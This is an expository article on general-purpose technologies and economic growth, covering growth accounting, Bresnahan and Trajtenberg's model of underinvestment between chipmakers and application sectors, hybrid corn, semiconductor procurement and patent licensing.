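# General-purpose technologies and economic growth

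## What is a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention in those industries more worthwhile. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. The idea is part of growth theory, which economists use to explain why an hour of work produces so much more now than it did a century or two ago, and why output per hour has risen faster in some periods than in others. The term seems to come from *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. The two economists were responding to how their colleagues measured technology, which was mostly as the growth in output left over after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital.

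### Growth accounting and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because the workforce has become more skilled, or because the same people with the same equipment somehow produce more. Growth accounting puts a number on each of these:

$$g_{Y/H} = s_K \, g_{K/H} + s_L \, g_q + g_A$$

Each $g$ is a yearly growth rate. $Y$ is output, $H$ is hours worked, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, software and so on) and $q$ is an index of the make-up of the workforce by age, education and sex. The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of capital and labour in total costs. $A$ is total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all measured inputs. Statisticians can measure everything in the equation except $g_A$, so they calculate it as the remainder.

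The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) covers private American business outside farming. From 2019 to 2025, labour productivity grew 2.2 per cent a year. Capital per hour also grew 2.2 per cent a year and, with a cost share of about 0.4 (implied by the Bureau's figures), accounts for 0.9 points of that growth. The workforce index grew 0.5 per cent a year and, with a weight of about 0.6, accounts for another 0.3 points. The remaining 1.0 point is growth in total factor productivity, which nobody measures directly. From 2007 to 2019, labour productivity grew only 1.5 per cent a year and total factor productivity 0.6 per cent, so total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point pickup.

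This remainder is an imprecise measure of technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats it as the joint effect of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and other factors. It also leaves out some technology, because equipment that firms buy counts as capital. In the 1990s, computers and other information-processing equipment contributed 0.5 percentage points of the 2.2 per cent yearly growth in labour productivity through the capital term alone.

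### From a single number to a tree

Growth models have traditionally written output as $A \cdot f(K, L)$, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, and the single number $A$ represents the whole state of technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg objected that such a model cannot distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". If each saves firms a billion dollars in its first year, each raises $A$ by the same amount, even though engineers will go on to build thousands of inventions around the microprocessor and hardly any around the gadget.

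Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey point out a further problem with representing technology as a single number in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Because $A$ multiplies output, any advance in technology has to raise output and productivity at once. The model doesn't allow for an important technology arriving without a change in measured productivity, so economists cannot use it to study such cases.

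Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pictured technologies as a tree, with two levels in the simplest case. The top level contains a handful of basic technologies, perhaps only one, each performing a generic function. The lower level contains the many products and industries that use these functions. The generic function of the steam engine, and later the electric motor, was continuous rotary motion. The generic function of semiconductors, the materials from which computer chips are made, was binary logic, which is performed by circuits built from elements that are either on or off.

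A general-purpose technology meets three criteria, one of which is wide use. Transistors were first used in hearing aids, then in radios, and then in television sets and computers, and the microprocessor later opened up more uses. Even carburetion, the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine, could become a computing problem, because almost any electromechanical device works through a series of steps that turn an input into an outcome, and binary circuits can carry out most such steps.

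Digital circuits often do the work of mechanical parts wastefully. In a digital clock, for example, a chain of identical circuits, each halving the speed, replaces the gear train. But the same small circuit also works in a computer or a tape unit, while gears come in many sizes and tooth counts. Manufacturers could therefore make the circuit in enormous volume, which made it cheap enough that the waste no longer mattered.

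That fall in cost illustrates the criterion of continued improvement. An integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s, over a hundred thousand in the early 1980s and about a million by the early 1990s. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent about two decades later. Improvement also spreads the technology's use, because industries that once found it too expensive or too crude later adopt it.

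The remaining criterion, innovational complementarity, connects general-purpose technologies to growth. An application sector is an industry that uses the general technology as an input and does its own inventing around it. Innovational complementarity means that improving the general technology raises the payoff to invention in application sectors, and that invention in those sectors raises the payoff to improving the general technology. Banks, for example, were among the earliest users of mainframe computers. They wrote most of the software themselves and changed their procedures to suit it, and each improvement in computers made that work more worthwhile. Every new use in turn enlarged the market for better chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model this feedback formally. Its benefits go beyond the money users save when an input gets cheaper. Electric motors reduced manufacturers' power costs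 but also let them redesign their factories, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg judge that the motor contributed far more than the saving on power.

### The six characteristics

Bekar and colleagues work with a longer list. On their account a general-purpose technology has six characteristics:

1. It develops together with the technologies that support it. Engineers use computers to design and make chips, which then go into better computers.
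2. It enables many further inventions that would have been impossible or uneconomic without it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the Internet possible.
3. Some of what it enables changes economic, political or social life, as social media have changed political communication.
4. It has no close substitutes. Most modern devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else.
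5. It has a wide array of applications. These may be many different uses, as with electricity, or one use that nearly every industry needs, as with railways.
6. It starts out crude and evolves. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and there is no agreed date in between at which it became one.

Much of this restates the earlier criteria in more detail. The requirement that there be no close substitutes adds to them, but Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) dispute it in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, noting that gas and electricity competed for the household market in the 1930s.

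Bekar and colleagues do not require a general-purpose technology to have a single generic function, partly because people can argue endlessly about what that function is. Steam engines, for example, at first produced back-and-forth motion, but one could say that their real contribution was power that a factory could use in any location. More importantly, Bekar and colleagues do not require any effect on economy-wide growth, though some economists do. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) reserved the term for methods important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact".

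If a technology qualifies as general-purpose only once it has had a large effect on the economy, the definition settles whether such technologies always have large effects, a question that research should answer. Lasers, for example, qualify under the six characteristics because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and many later developments depended on them. Yet they caused no great disruption, which Bekar and colleagues attribute to how easily they fitted into the existing structure of the economy.

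In this literature, a technology is strictly a body of knowledge about how to do something of economic value, and a machine merely embodies that knowledge. Electricity, for example, is the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current. The dynamo, alternator, transformer and transmission line all contributed to that knowledge, which is one reason start dates for general-purpose technologies are always somewhat arbitrary.

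Bekar and colleagues distinguish technologies from general-purpose principles, which people use to develop a range of technologies. Mechanical advantage, by which a small force acting over a long distance can move a heavy load over a short one, is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. Understanding the genetic code was likewise only a principle until biologists found enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen point and learned to sort and join the fragments, which made biotechnology usable by manufacturers.

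### How many are there?

The number of general-purpose technologies depends heavily on the definition. Some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more controversially, information technology. They see these as extreme cases, far more important than ordinary inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg allowed for a handful in any period.

The list grows again if the wording of the definition changes slightly. Bekar and colleagues offer one definition that requires a technology to have "many uses" across most of the economy, and another that requires only that it be "widely used". The looser definition includes the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane, each of which does one job that almost everyone needs done. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 book *Economic Transformations* lists 24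 technologies over about ten thousand years, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, including ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production.

Bekar and colleagues prefer the broad definition because it lets them study how general-purpose technologies interact and replace one another, which is hard to do with one per era. But the broad definition makes it less clear which technologies qualify. In his review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) wondered why ships made the list when the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical device, did not. Claims about how general-purpose technologies affect growth rest on three cases under the narrow definition and two dozen under the broad one, but most of the two dozen predate any usable productivity statistics.

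### Hybrid corn and the method of invention

Hybrid corn is not among the 24 technologies, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite it as an agricultural example close to what they had in mind. The study they cite predates the term "general-purpose technology" by 35 years.

To produce hybrid corn, breeders first pollinate corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discard the poor ones. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some crosses do markedly better than the original corn. The botanist G.H. Shull suggested this method in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to sell because it had to grow on a weak inbred plant. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, got round the problem by crossing two crosses, so that the seed grew on a vigorous plant. Commercial use grew rapidly in the 1930s, and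 in Iowa the share of corn land under hybrid seed rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

Farmers in some places took longer than others to adopt hybrid corn, and Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why. He began by noting that hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing" rather than a single invention that farmers everywhere could adopt. Breeders had to use the method afresh to develop a suitable corn for each locality. Economists now use the phrase "method of invention" for any technology that raises the productivity of research.

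To compare areas, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share $P$ of corn land under hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

$$P(t) = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $t$ is time, $a$ sets when the spread begins, $b$ is its speed and $C$ is the ceiling at which it levels off. He found that profit explained much of the variation in all three. Griliches (1960) retold the results for a general scientific audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. Seed companies went first to areas with a dense market for seed. Parts of Iowa and Illinois reached 10 per cent hybrid seed in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers adopted later partly because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s.

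Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 per cent more everywhere, so they added more bushels on good land than on poor land. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share planted with hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, later applied Griliches's approach to the modern crop varieties that spread through developing countries.

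### Spillovers, private returns and social returns

A spillover is a benefit from one party's invention that reaches others who did not pay for it. Most of the gain from hybrid corn, for example, went to people other than its inventors. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, first published in 1992, Griliches (1998) distinguishes two things called spillovers. In the first, a buyer gets a better product for less than the improvement is worth. Competition among computer makers, for instance, passed most of the benefit of their progress on to the industries that bought computers. In the second, one research team borrows ideas from another. Makers of photographic equipment and of scientific instruments may learn a great deal from each other's research even if they buy little from each other. Griliches regards only the borrowing of ideas as a true knowledge spillover, since better price statistics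 would in principle account for the first kind of benefit.

Because of spillovers, the private return to an invention (what the inventor earns) differs from the social return (what everyone together gains). Griliches estimated the social return to hybrid corn by valuing the extra yield, discounting current and future gains to the present, and comparing them with the accumulated cost of the research. The benefits came to about seven times the cost. The yearly rate of return was around 40 per cent, which is very high, though people misread the result as a return of 700 per cent.

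That figure is for publicly funded research. For private industry, Griliches cites a 1977 study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues of 17 innovations, mostly in manufacturing, which counted failed rivals' research spending and competitors' lost profits as costs. The median private return was 25 per cent a year and the median social return 56 per cent. Griliches warns that such case studies concentrate on successful inventions, so both figures are probably too high for research in general. It is less clear that this selection exaggerates the gap between them. The gap matters for judging whether firms do too little research, because they look mainly at their own return.

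## How does a general technology spur specific inventions, and do markets invest enough?

The firm that makes a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it each profit from the other's inventions, whereas most of the gain from hybrid corn went from its inventors to everyone else. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled how much each side will invent and concluded that both will usually invent too little, and that no price for the general technology gives both the right incentive.

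### How each side responds to the other

Take computer chips as the general technology. The model sums up their quality (speed, number of transistors and so on) in one number, $z$, and their price in another, $w$. An application sector $a$, such as the makers of personal computers, takes both as given and chooses its own level of technology, $T_a$, which might stand for the performance of its computers. It picks $T_a$ to maximise

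$$\pi^a(w, z, T_a) - C^a(T_a)$$

Here $\pi^a$ is the sector's payoff before research costs, and $C^a$ is the cost of the research needed to reach $T_a$. The payoff rises with the quality of chips and falls with their price. Each step in $T_a$ costs more than the one before.

Innovational complementarity now has an exact meaning. For every sector that buys chips,

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi^a}{\partial z \, \partial T_a} > 0$$

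The better the chips, the more computer makers gain from a given improvement in their own technology. This is a stronger condition than better chips making them richer. A cheaper metal for the casing would also make them richer, but it might not change how much they gain from designing a better computer.

The sector keeps raising $T_a$ until the last step only just pays for itself. When chips improve, each step pays more, so the sector goes further. Economists call the resulting rule, which gives the best $T_a$ for each $z$ and $w$, a reaction function. Its slope is

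$$\frac{dT_a}{dz} = \frac{\pi^a_{zT}}{C^a_{TT} - \pi^a_{TT}} > 0$$

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. The numerator is the complementarity. The denominator measures how quickly further research becomes more expensive and less rewarding. A sector therefore responds strongly to better chips if they make its own research much more valuable and it still has cheap improvements left to make.

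The number of sectors that can use chips profitably also rises as $z$ goes up or $w$ comes down.

On the other side is the chipmaker, which the model treats as a single firm. Each chip costs $c$ to make, and sector $a$ buys a quantity $X^a$. The chipmaker chooses $z$ to maximise

$$(w - c) \sum_a X^a(w, z, T_a) - C^g(z)$$

where $C^g$ is its research cost. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the complementarity carries over into demand, so that a quality improvement adds more to chip sales when the application sectors have better technology of their own. The chipmaker's reaction function then slopes upward too.

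The market settles where neither side wants to change its choice given the other's. Because each side invests more when the other does (both reaction functions slope upward), there may be several such points, such as one with poor chips and few uses and one with good chips and many. An economy could get stuck at the poor one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider only the best point the market can reach, which makes their case harder to prove.

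### Why both sides invest too little

Even at that best point, each side ignores some of the benefit it creates. The chipmaker pays the whole cost of a better chip, but computer makers keep part of the gain. Likewise, when computer makers pay the whole cost of a better computer, the chipmaker gains by selling more chips at a markup. The benefit that the maker of the general technology and an application sector each give the other without full payment is called the vertical externality.

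Application sectors also benefit one another by enlarging the market for the general technology, an effect called a horizontal externality. When car makers find new uses for chips, the chipmaker has more reason to improve them, and hospitals and banks then get better chips. Car makers have no reason to consider that benefit to others when deciding how much research to do.

Proposition 1 of the model compares the market with an imaginary planner who maximises the total payoff minus all research costs. The planner sells chips at cost. Whenever the market price is above cost, the planner chooses better chips and better technology in every application sector than the market does, and at least as many sectors use chips.

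In the proof, both of the market's reaction functions lie below the planner's. A sector with better technology buys more chips, so a markup costs it more the further it advances. At any given $z$, it therefore chooses a lower $T_a$ than the planner would. The chipmaker counts only its own extra profit from a better chip, while the planner counts the gain to all users. The two shortfalls reinforce each other. Worse chips discourage application research, which shrinks the market for chips and makes them worse still, and some sectors drop out altogether.

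The step about the chipmaker needs an assumption:

$$\pi^g_z \le \sum_a \pi^a_z$$

This requires the chipmaker's extra profit from a slightly better chip ($\pi^g_z$) to be no larger than the total that application sectors would gain from it if chips sold at cost. The condition is not guaranteed to hold, because a monopolist sets quality according to what the next sale will bring in, which can differ from what quality is worth to all its customers together. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find the assumption plausible because it implies that the chipmaker's share of the total benefit does not grow as chips improve. It could fail if, for example, a supplier got so far ahead of its rivals that it could charge for an ever larger part of the benefit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think the proposition may sometimes hold even then, but they could not establish when.

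The problem would remain under any plausible pricing rule, so monopoly is not its root cause. Selling chips at cost would give application sectors the right incentive, but the chipmaker would earn nothing from its research and would stop doing any. To earn the full social return, the chipmaker would have to charge each customer exactly what the chips were worth to that customer, and application sectors would then gain nothing from their own research. Any price in between leaves at least one side, and normally both, with less than the full return.

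### A worked example

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose each application sector that uses chips creates a surplus of

$$z + T + 0.5zT$$

The last term is the complementarity. Instead of setting a price, the chipmaker takes a share $s$ of this surplus and the sector keeps the rest. Research costs $T^2/2$ in each sector and $4z^2$ for the chipmaker. With $n$ identical sectors, the two reaction functions are

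$$T = (1-s)(1 + 0.5z) \qquad z = \frac{sn}{8}(1 + 0.5T)$$

Solving them together gives the results below. Net surplus is the total for everyone after research costs.

| Sectors | Arrangement | $z$ | $T$ | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chipmaker takes nothing ($s = 0$) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Even split ($s = 1/2$) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 2.90 |
| 4 | Chipmaker takes everything ($s = 1$) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
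| 4 | Planner | 0.86 | 1.43 | 4.57 |
| 8 | Even split ($s = 1/2$) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8.89 |
| 8 | Planner | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |

With four sectors and an even split, both $z$ and $T$ are less than half of what the planner would choose. Changing the split to the best share, about 0.41, raises net surplus only from 2.90 to 2.95, which is less than two-thirds of the planner's 4.57.

The rows for eight sectors show the horizontal externality. When four more sectors join the market, each of the original four earns 0.56 after its research costs instead of 0.33, because the larger market pays for better chips. But the market achieves only 56 per cent of the planner's surplus with eight sectors, down from 63 per cent with four. In this example, at least, the economy loses more from leaving the two sides to act separately when the technology is more general.

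### Foresight and timing

In the model so far, each side chooses only once. To study how the process unfolds over time, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg borrowed a framework from *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987), which models two rival producers taking turns to set their output. Here the chipmaker brings out a new generation of chips, the application sectors develop products that use it, and the chipmaker then develops the next generation with those products in mind. Taking turns suits this case because one side has to see the other's product before it can finish its own, though it is an odd assumption for rivals in the same market.

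Each side $i$ now maximises its payoffs over time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \delta^k \, \pi^i(z_{t+k}, T_{t+k})$$

The discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the next turn gets relative to the present one. If $\delta$ is zero, $z$ and $T$ end up at the same levels as when each side chooses only once. A higher $\delta$ makes both settle at higher levels. At $\delta = 0$, a chipmaker acts as if computers would never change. A chipmaker that looks ahead has a further reason to improve its chips, because better chips lead to better computers, which in turn sell more chips.

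Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret $\delta$, which normally reflects interest rates and impatience, as how well a firm can foresee the other side's technology. Their reason is that a firm with no idea what the other side will do next acts as if it didn't care. They admit that this is a shortcut and that a proper treatment would model the uncertainty itself. But on this interpretation, firms and governments can change $\delta$.

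In 1991, for example, computer makers already knew that Intel's next microprocessor was due in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the current one. They could begin designing around it, though some of the work had to wait until they had the chip in hand. Intel learned from the other direction. It made other circuits for personal computers at no profit, partly to find out what its future microprocessors would need to do. If $\tau$ is the time needed to develop a generation and $\theta$ is the proportion of the work that has to wait for the other side, the effective length of a turn is $\theta\tau$. With an interest rate of $r$, the discount factor is then

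$$\delta = e^{-r\theta\tau}$$

The more the two sides tell each other, the smaller $\theta$ becomes and the closer $\delta$ gets to 1.

Firms share little of this information when they deal with each other only through the market. Each improvement they make to their technology is smaller, and they stop at a lower level. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg sum this up as "too little, too late".

### What the model implies for growth

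When chips and computers both improve, the extra surplus has three sources: what each side gains from its own improvement, what it gains from the other's, and a joint gain that arises only when both improve. In the worked example, raising $z$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to a sector's surplus, and so does raising $T$ from 0 to 1. Raising both adds 2.5, of which 0.5 is the joint gain.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turned this into an equation for the growth of total factor productivity, $f_t$, that researchers could in principle estimate:

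$$f_t = \lambda + \beta_g C^g_t + \beta_A \sum_a C^a_t + \beta_{gA} \, C^g_t \sum_a C^a_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$C^g_t$ is research spending on the general technology in year $t$, and $\sum_a C^a_t$ is total research spending in the application sectors. The constant $\lambda$ covers growth from other sources, and $\varepsilon_t$ is an error term. Ordinary growth equations contain only total research spending, but here growth also depends on how that spending is divided between the general technology and the application sectors.

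Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect $\beta_g$ to be much larger than $\beta_A$, because a dollar of research on the general technology benefits every sector that uses it, while a dollar spent in one sector helps mainly that sector. This reasoning seems incomplete, because the comparison also depends on how much of the benefit the makers of general technologies keep, which is an empirical matter. In the worked example, the chipmaker already counts its sales to all the sectors when it decides how much to spend, and it stops when its share of the gain just covers the cost. With an even split, an extra dollar on either side therefore adds two dollars of surplus, however many sectors there are. General research returns more only if the chipmaker captures less than half. With a share of 0.4, an extra dollar adds \$2.50 when the chipmaker spends it and about \$1.67 when an application sector does.

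A different kind of model supports the broader claim that the distribution of research matters as well as the total. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) used patent citations to map the network through which inventions in one field contribute to inventions in others. They showed that a planner who cares about long-term growth should direct more research to the fields at the centre of this network, though less so in countries that get much of their knowledge from abroad. Their model links fields through flows of ideas rather than sales of an input, so they do not test whether $\beta_g$ exceeds $\beta_A$.

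The interaction term is more distinctive. If innovational complementarity exists, $\beta_{gA}$ should be positive, meaning research on each side is more productive when the other side does more. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also expect it to be largest early in a general technology's life and to shrink later. Once it has faded, the technology no longer drives growth in the way the model describes. They suspect that institutions then become a further problem because they change more slowly than technologies. A country may be left with institutions that worked well for the old general technology but suit the new one badly.

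They also suggested comparing countries. Where firms exchange technical information more freely, both the returns to research and the amount of research should be higher. They did not estimate the equation. Estimating it would require hard-to-assemble research figures for nearly all the sectors that use a given technology.

### Large early buyers

If each side is waiting for the other, a buyer with unusual needs can get innovation started. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point to the American military in the 1950s and 1960s, which wanted electronic components far beyond what the industry could make, would pay a great deal for them, and took on some of the risk by promising to buy. The resulting advances benefited everyone else who used electronics. Private buyers can do the same, as the telephone company AT&T (the Bell System) and the computer maker IBM did in microelectronics. In the nineteenth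 century, railways and steamships created a similar demand for better metals, because they needed steel rails and boilers that could hold high-pressure steam.

Integrated circuits show why a new technology's first buyers may have to be unusual. The Computer History Museum's *1962* recounts that early integrated circuits were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the separate transistors that did the same job. Designers of spacecraft and missiles were among the few customers who cared enough about size and power consumption to pay for them. NASA's Apollo guidance computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, making Apollo the largest user until the Minuteman II missile overtook it around 1965.

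Mowery (2011) reports in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the government bought all of the integrated circuits sold in the United States in 1962, worth \$4 million. By 1965 its share had fallen to 55 per cent of a \$79 million market, and by 1978 to 10 per cent of a \$2.1 billion market. Government purchases still grew about fiftyfold from 1962 to 1978, while sales to other buyers rose from nothing to almost \$1.9 billion.

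The cost of producing early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number made doubled, so military orders helped to bring prices down to a level that commercial users could afford. In the model's terms, $w$ fell and new sectors entered.

The way the military bought semiconductors also mattered. It paid for little of the research behind the integrated circuit at Texas Instruments, but Mowery argues that the prospect of large orders worked much like a prize and led the company to spend its own money. New firms held only 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors in 1959, yet they made 63 per cent of the industry's sales and often won procurement contracts. The military also required a "second source", another American firm that could make an identical part. To comply, suppliers had to share designs and production methods, which spread knowledge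 through the industry.

This worked while the government was a large part of the market. In 1980 the Department of Defense started a programme to develop very fast integrated circuits for military use. The department planned to spend a little over \$200 million over six years, but spent nearly \$900 million over ten and missed its objectives. By then commercial customers dominated demand, and chipmakers followed them.

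Nobody can observe how integrated circuits would have developed without the Cold War. The closest comparison is Western Europe, where defence ministries gave most of their research funding and orders to established suppliers and the semiconductor industry developed differently. But Western Europe differed from the United States in too many other ways to isolate the effect of procurement.

*Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) tested part of the argument on a larger dataset, matching \$4.2 trillion of American government contracts to publicly traded firms. Research contracts often carry an unstated promise that a firm that does well will later get the production contract without competing for it. Firms that won research contracts went on to invest more of their own money in scientific research. The working-paper version, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific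 Research*, adds that this effect has weakened as the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts.

In *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (2025), however, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found a link between the private returns to research contracts and later production work only for noncompetitive awards to firms that were large or did their own manufacturing. Such guaranteed demand therefore seems to favour established companies, whereas new companies made many of the sales in the early semiconductor industry. Both studies cover government contracts in general. They are evidence that a promised market leads firms to do more research, but they do not show that the benefits reach other industries.

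### Contracts, bargaining and shared plans

The two sides can also agree on what each will develop. Suppose, in the worked example with four sectors and an even split, that the chipmaker and one sector sign a binding contract to choose $z$ and $T$ to maximise their joint profit. Chip quality rises from 0.32 to 0.45, and the contracting sector's $T$ rises from 0.58 to 1.22. Profit in each of the other three sectors, which are not part of the contract, rises from 0.33 to 0.41.

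Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove the general version of this result, that contracts benefit outsiders too, so every sector would prefer that another sector sign the contract. Courts may also struggle to enforce an agreement about inventions that do not exist yet. For a long time, IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications were big enough to coordinate the firms around them without formal contracts. Once they faced more competition, firms turned to alliances, standards committees and publicity about upcoming products, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think probably capture only a small part of the missing benefit.

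In a looser agreement, the two sides settle only how to split revenue, and each decides how much to invest. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyzes this arrangement for general-purpose AI models, which one company develops and others adapt to particular uses. The developer and a specialist first bargain over revenue shares, then the developer invests, and then the specialist does. The two can agree to share profits even when one faces much higher costs, because the specialist can threaten to walk away. Depending on costs and revenues in its field, a specialist will improve the model before selling it, sell it as it is, or stay out. Bargaining over shares amounts to choosing $s$, and it can avoid a bad split. But each side still pays all of its own costs and receives only part of the revenue, so both still have reason to underinvest.

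Developers of AI models can also choose how much to disclose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a developer that sets both the price and the openness of its model while a separate company invests in the application. The developer can influence that investment through openness as well as price.

Sharing plans is less ambitious than sharing revenue, and it corresponds to raising $\delta$ in the dynamic model. The best-known attempt is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers founded in 1987. The federal government at first paid half of its \$200 million annual budget. According to Mowery, the founders intended competing chipmakers to share sensitive manufacturing know-how, but the chipmakers never did. SEMATECH turned instead to cooperation between chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, and drew up "roadmaps" of the technology the industry would need over the next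 five years.

Cooperation between suppliers and customers lasted longer than cooperation between rivals, which fits the model, since suppliers and customers gain from each other's progress. It is less clear whether SEMATECH did much good. The American industry recovered market share in the early 1990s, but largely because Japanese producers declined and new Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers bought American equipment. However, leading firms stayed in the consortium after federal funding ended, so they presumably found it useful.

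### Stronger patents

Governments could also try to give the maker of a general technology a larger share of the benefit, for example through stronger patents. When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote, people in the American semiconductor industry were asking for this, along with protection from foreign competition and looser antitrust rules. In the model, however, a larger $s$ encourages the chipmaker but discourages everyone who uses chips, so nobody can judge the policy by looking at chipmakers alone.

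Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, adds that a larger share may not even encourage the inventor it is meant for. The 1992 model assumes that the two sides know about each other. In practice, someone who invents a general technology may have no idea who will use it, particularly if the uses depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Let $V(A)$ be what invention $A$ is worth to its inventor on its own, $r$ its cost, and $V(A,B)$ the extra value from combining it with invention $B$. The expected profit from inventing $A$ first is

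$$V(A) - r + s_1 k V(A,B)$$

where $s_1$ is the first inventor's share of the extra value and $k$ is the probability that this inventor can find $B$ and see how it fits. Suppose, for illustration, that $A$ costs 10, is worth 8 on its own, and would create another 10 in combination with $B$. If $k$ is 1, a half share is enough to make $A$ worth inventing, with an expected profit of 3. If $k$ is 0.1, even the whole of the extra value leaves an expected loss of 1. Raising $s_1$ is then, in Bresnahan's phrase, "pushing on a rope". Bargaining in advance doesn't help either, because the inventors don't know whom to bargain with.

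Once $A$ is on the market, other inventors can see it and work out what to do with it. They know more than the first inventor did, so rewarding them is more likely to produce results. A broad patent on $A$ that covers uses its inventor never thought of takes that reward away. Bresnahan therefore favours narrow patents or open systems where the main obstacle is that the first inventor cannot foresee later uses. Sometimes the specific inventions come first. Several industries solve their own problems separately, and someone later notices what the solutions have in common and sells it to all of them.

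The transistor provides some evidence on how patents affect the users of a general technology. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented it in 1947. In 1952 AT&T, which was facing an antitrust suit, began licensing its transistor patents to anyone for a \$25,000 advance against royalties, and ran a nine-day course on how to make transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited 72 of the transistor patents. They compared these counts with those for patents from outside AT&T that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations.

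Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 per cent relative to the comparison group. More than two-fifths of the increase came from patents in other technical fields, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology. When a 1956 settlement of the antitrust suit forced AT&T to license its other patents too, citations to those rose by only about 17 per cent, and nearly all of that increase came from within the same field.

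AT&T cut its royalty from 5 per cent of the transistor's selling price to 2 per cent in 1953, and the 1956 settlement eliminated it. Nagler and colleagues found no further rise in citations after 1956. This suggests that access to the technology mattered more than its price, whereas in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model only price matters. But the royalties were already low, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a high royalty.

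Nagler and colleagues list other limits. The transistor was a once-in-a-century invention with no close match, although they got similar results by comparing how often different fields cited the same transistor patents. They cannot tell whether licensing produced more inventions or only made them happen sooner. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training. Companies that attended the courses responded more strongly for their size, but those that did not attend accounted for most of the total increase.

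The study also doesn't address the other side of the trade-off, whether open licensing would discourage future labs like Bell Laboratories from inventing general technologies. AT&T wanted the transistor for its own use. Mowery explains that it was looking for something to replace the huge numbers of relays and repeaters its growing telephone network would otherwise need. An inventor that is also a major user can profit without charging others much, but a company that only sells the general technology may need more protection.

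### What the model leaves out

The case for all these remedies rests on Proposition 1, which depends on simplifying assumptions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that whatever raises an application sector's payoff raises the benefit to society correspondingly. If much of a sector's research merely wins customers from rivals, the sector may do too much of it, and encouraging more would be a mistake. The dynamic version holds the price of the general technology fixed and assumes that all application sectors move at the same time, so it cannot explain why some industries adopt a technology decades after others. It also assumes that the general technology already exists.

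The model's main limit is that it covers only the general technology and the sectors that use it, with no labour market or market for savings. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledge that they infer growth from the payoffs within this cluster rather than modelling the whole economy. Because the model has no labour market, each sector can hire as many engineers as it wants without raising their pay or drawing them away from other work.

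The people who redesign factories around electric motors or write a bank's first software would otherwise have been producing something else. The model leaves out the output they give up while they prepare to use the general technology, so in the model an improvement in that technology can only add to total payoffs.

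## Why might growth slow when a new general technology arrives?

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998) built the cost of preparing for a general-purpose technology into a growth model of the whole economy, first circulated in 1994. In their model, output stagnates or falls when the technology arrives, and output takes off only years later. Several other economists soon produced models with a similar pattern. Bekar and colleagues note that these models were meant to explain an apparent link between major new technologies and a slowdown followed by a surge. The puzzle at the time was why productivity was not improving fast in the 1980s despite rapid improvements in computers.

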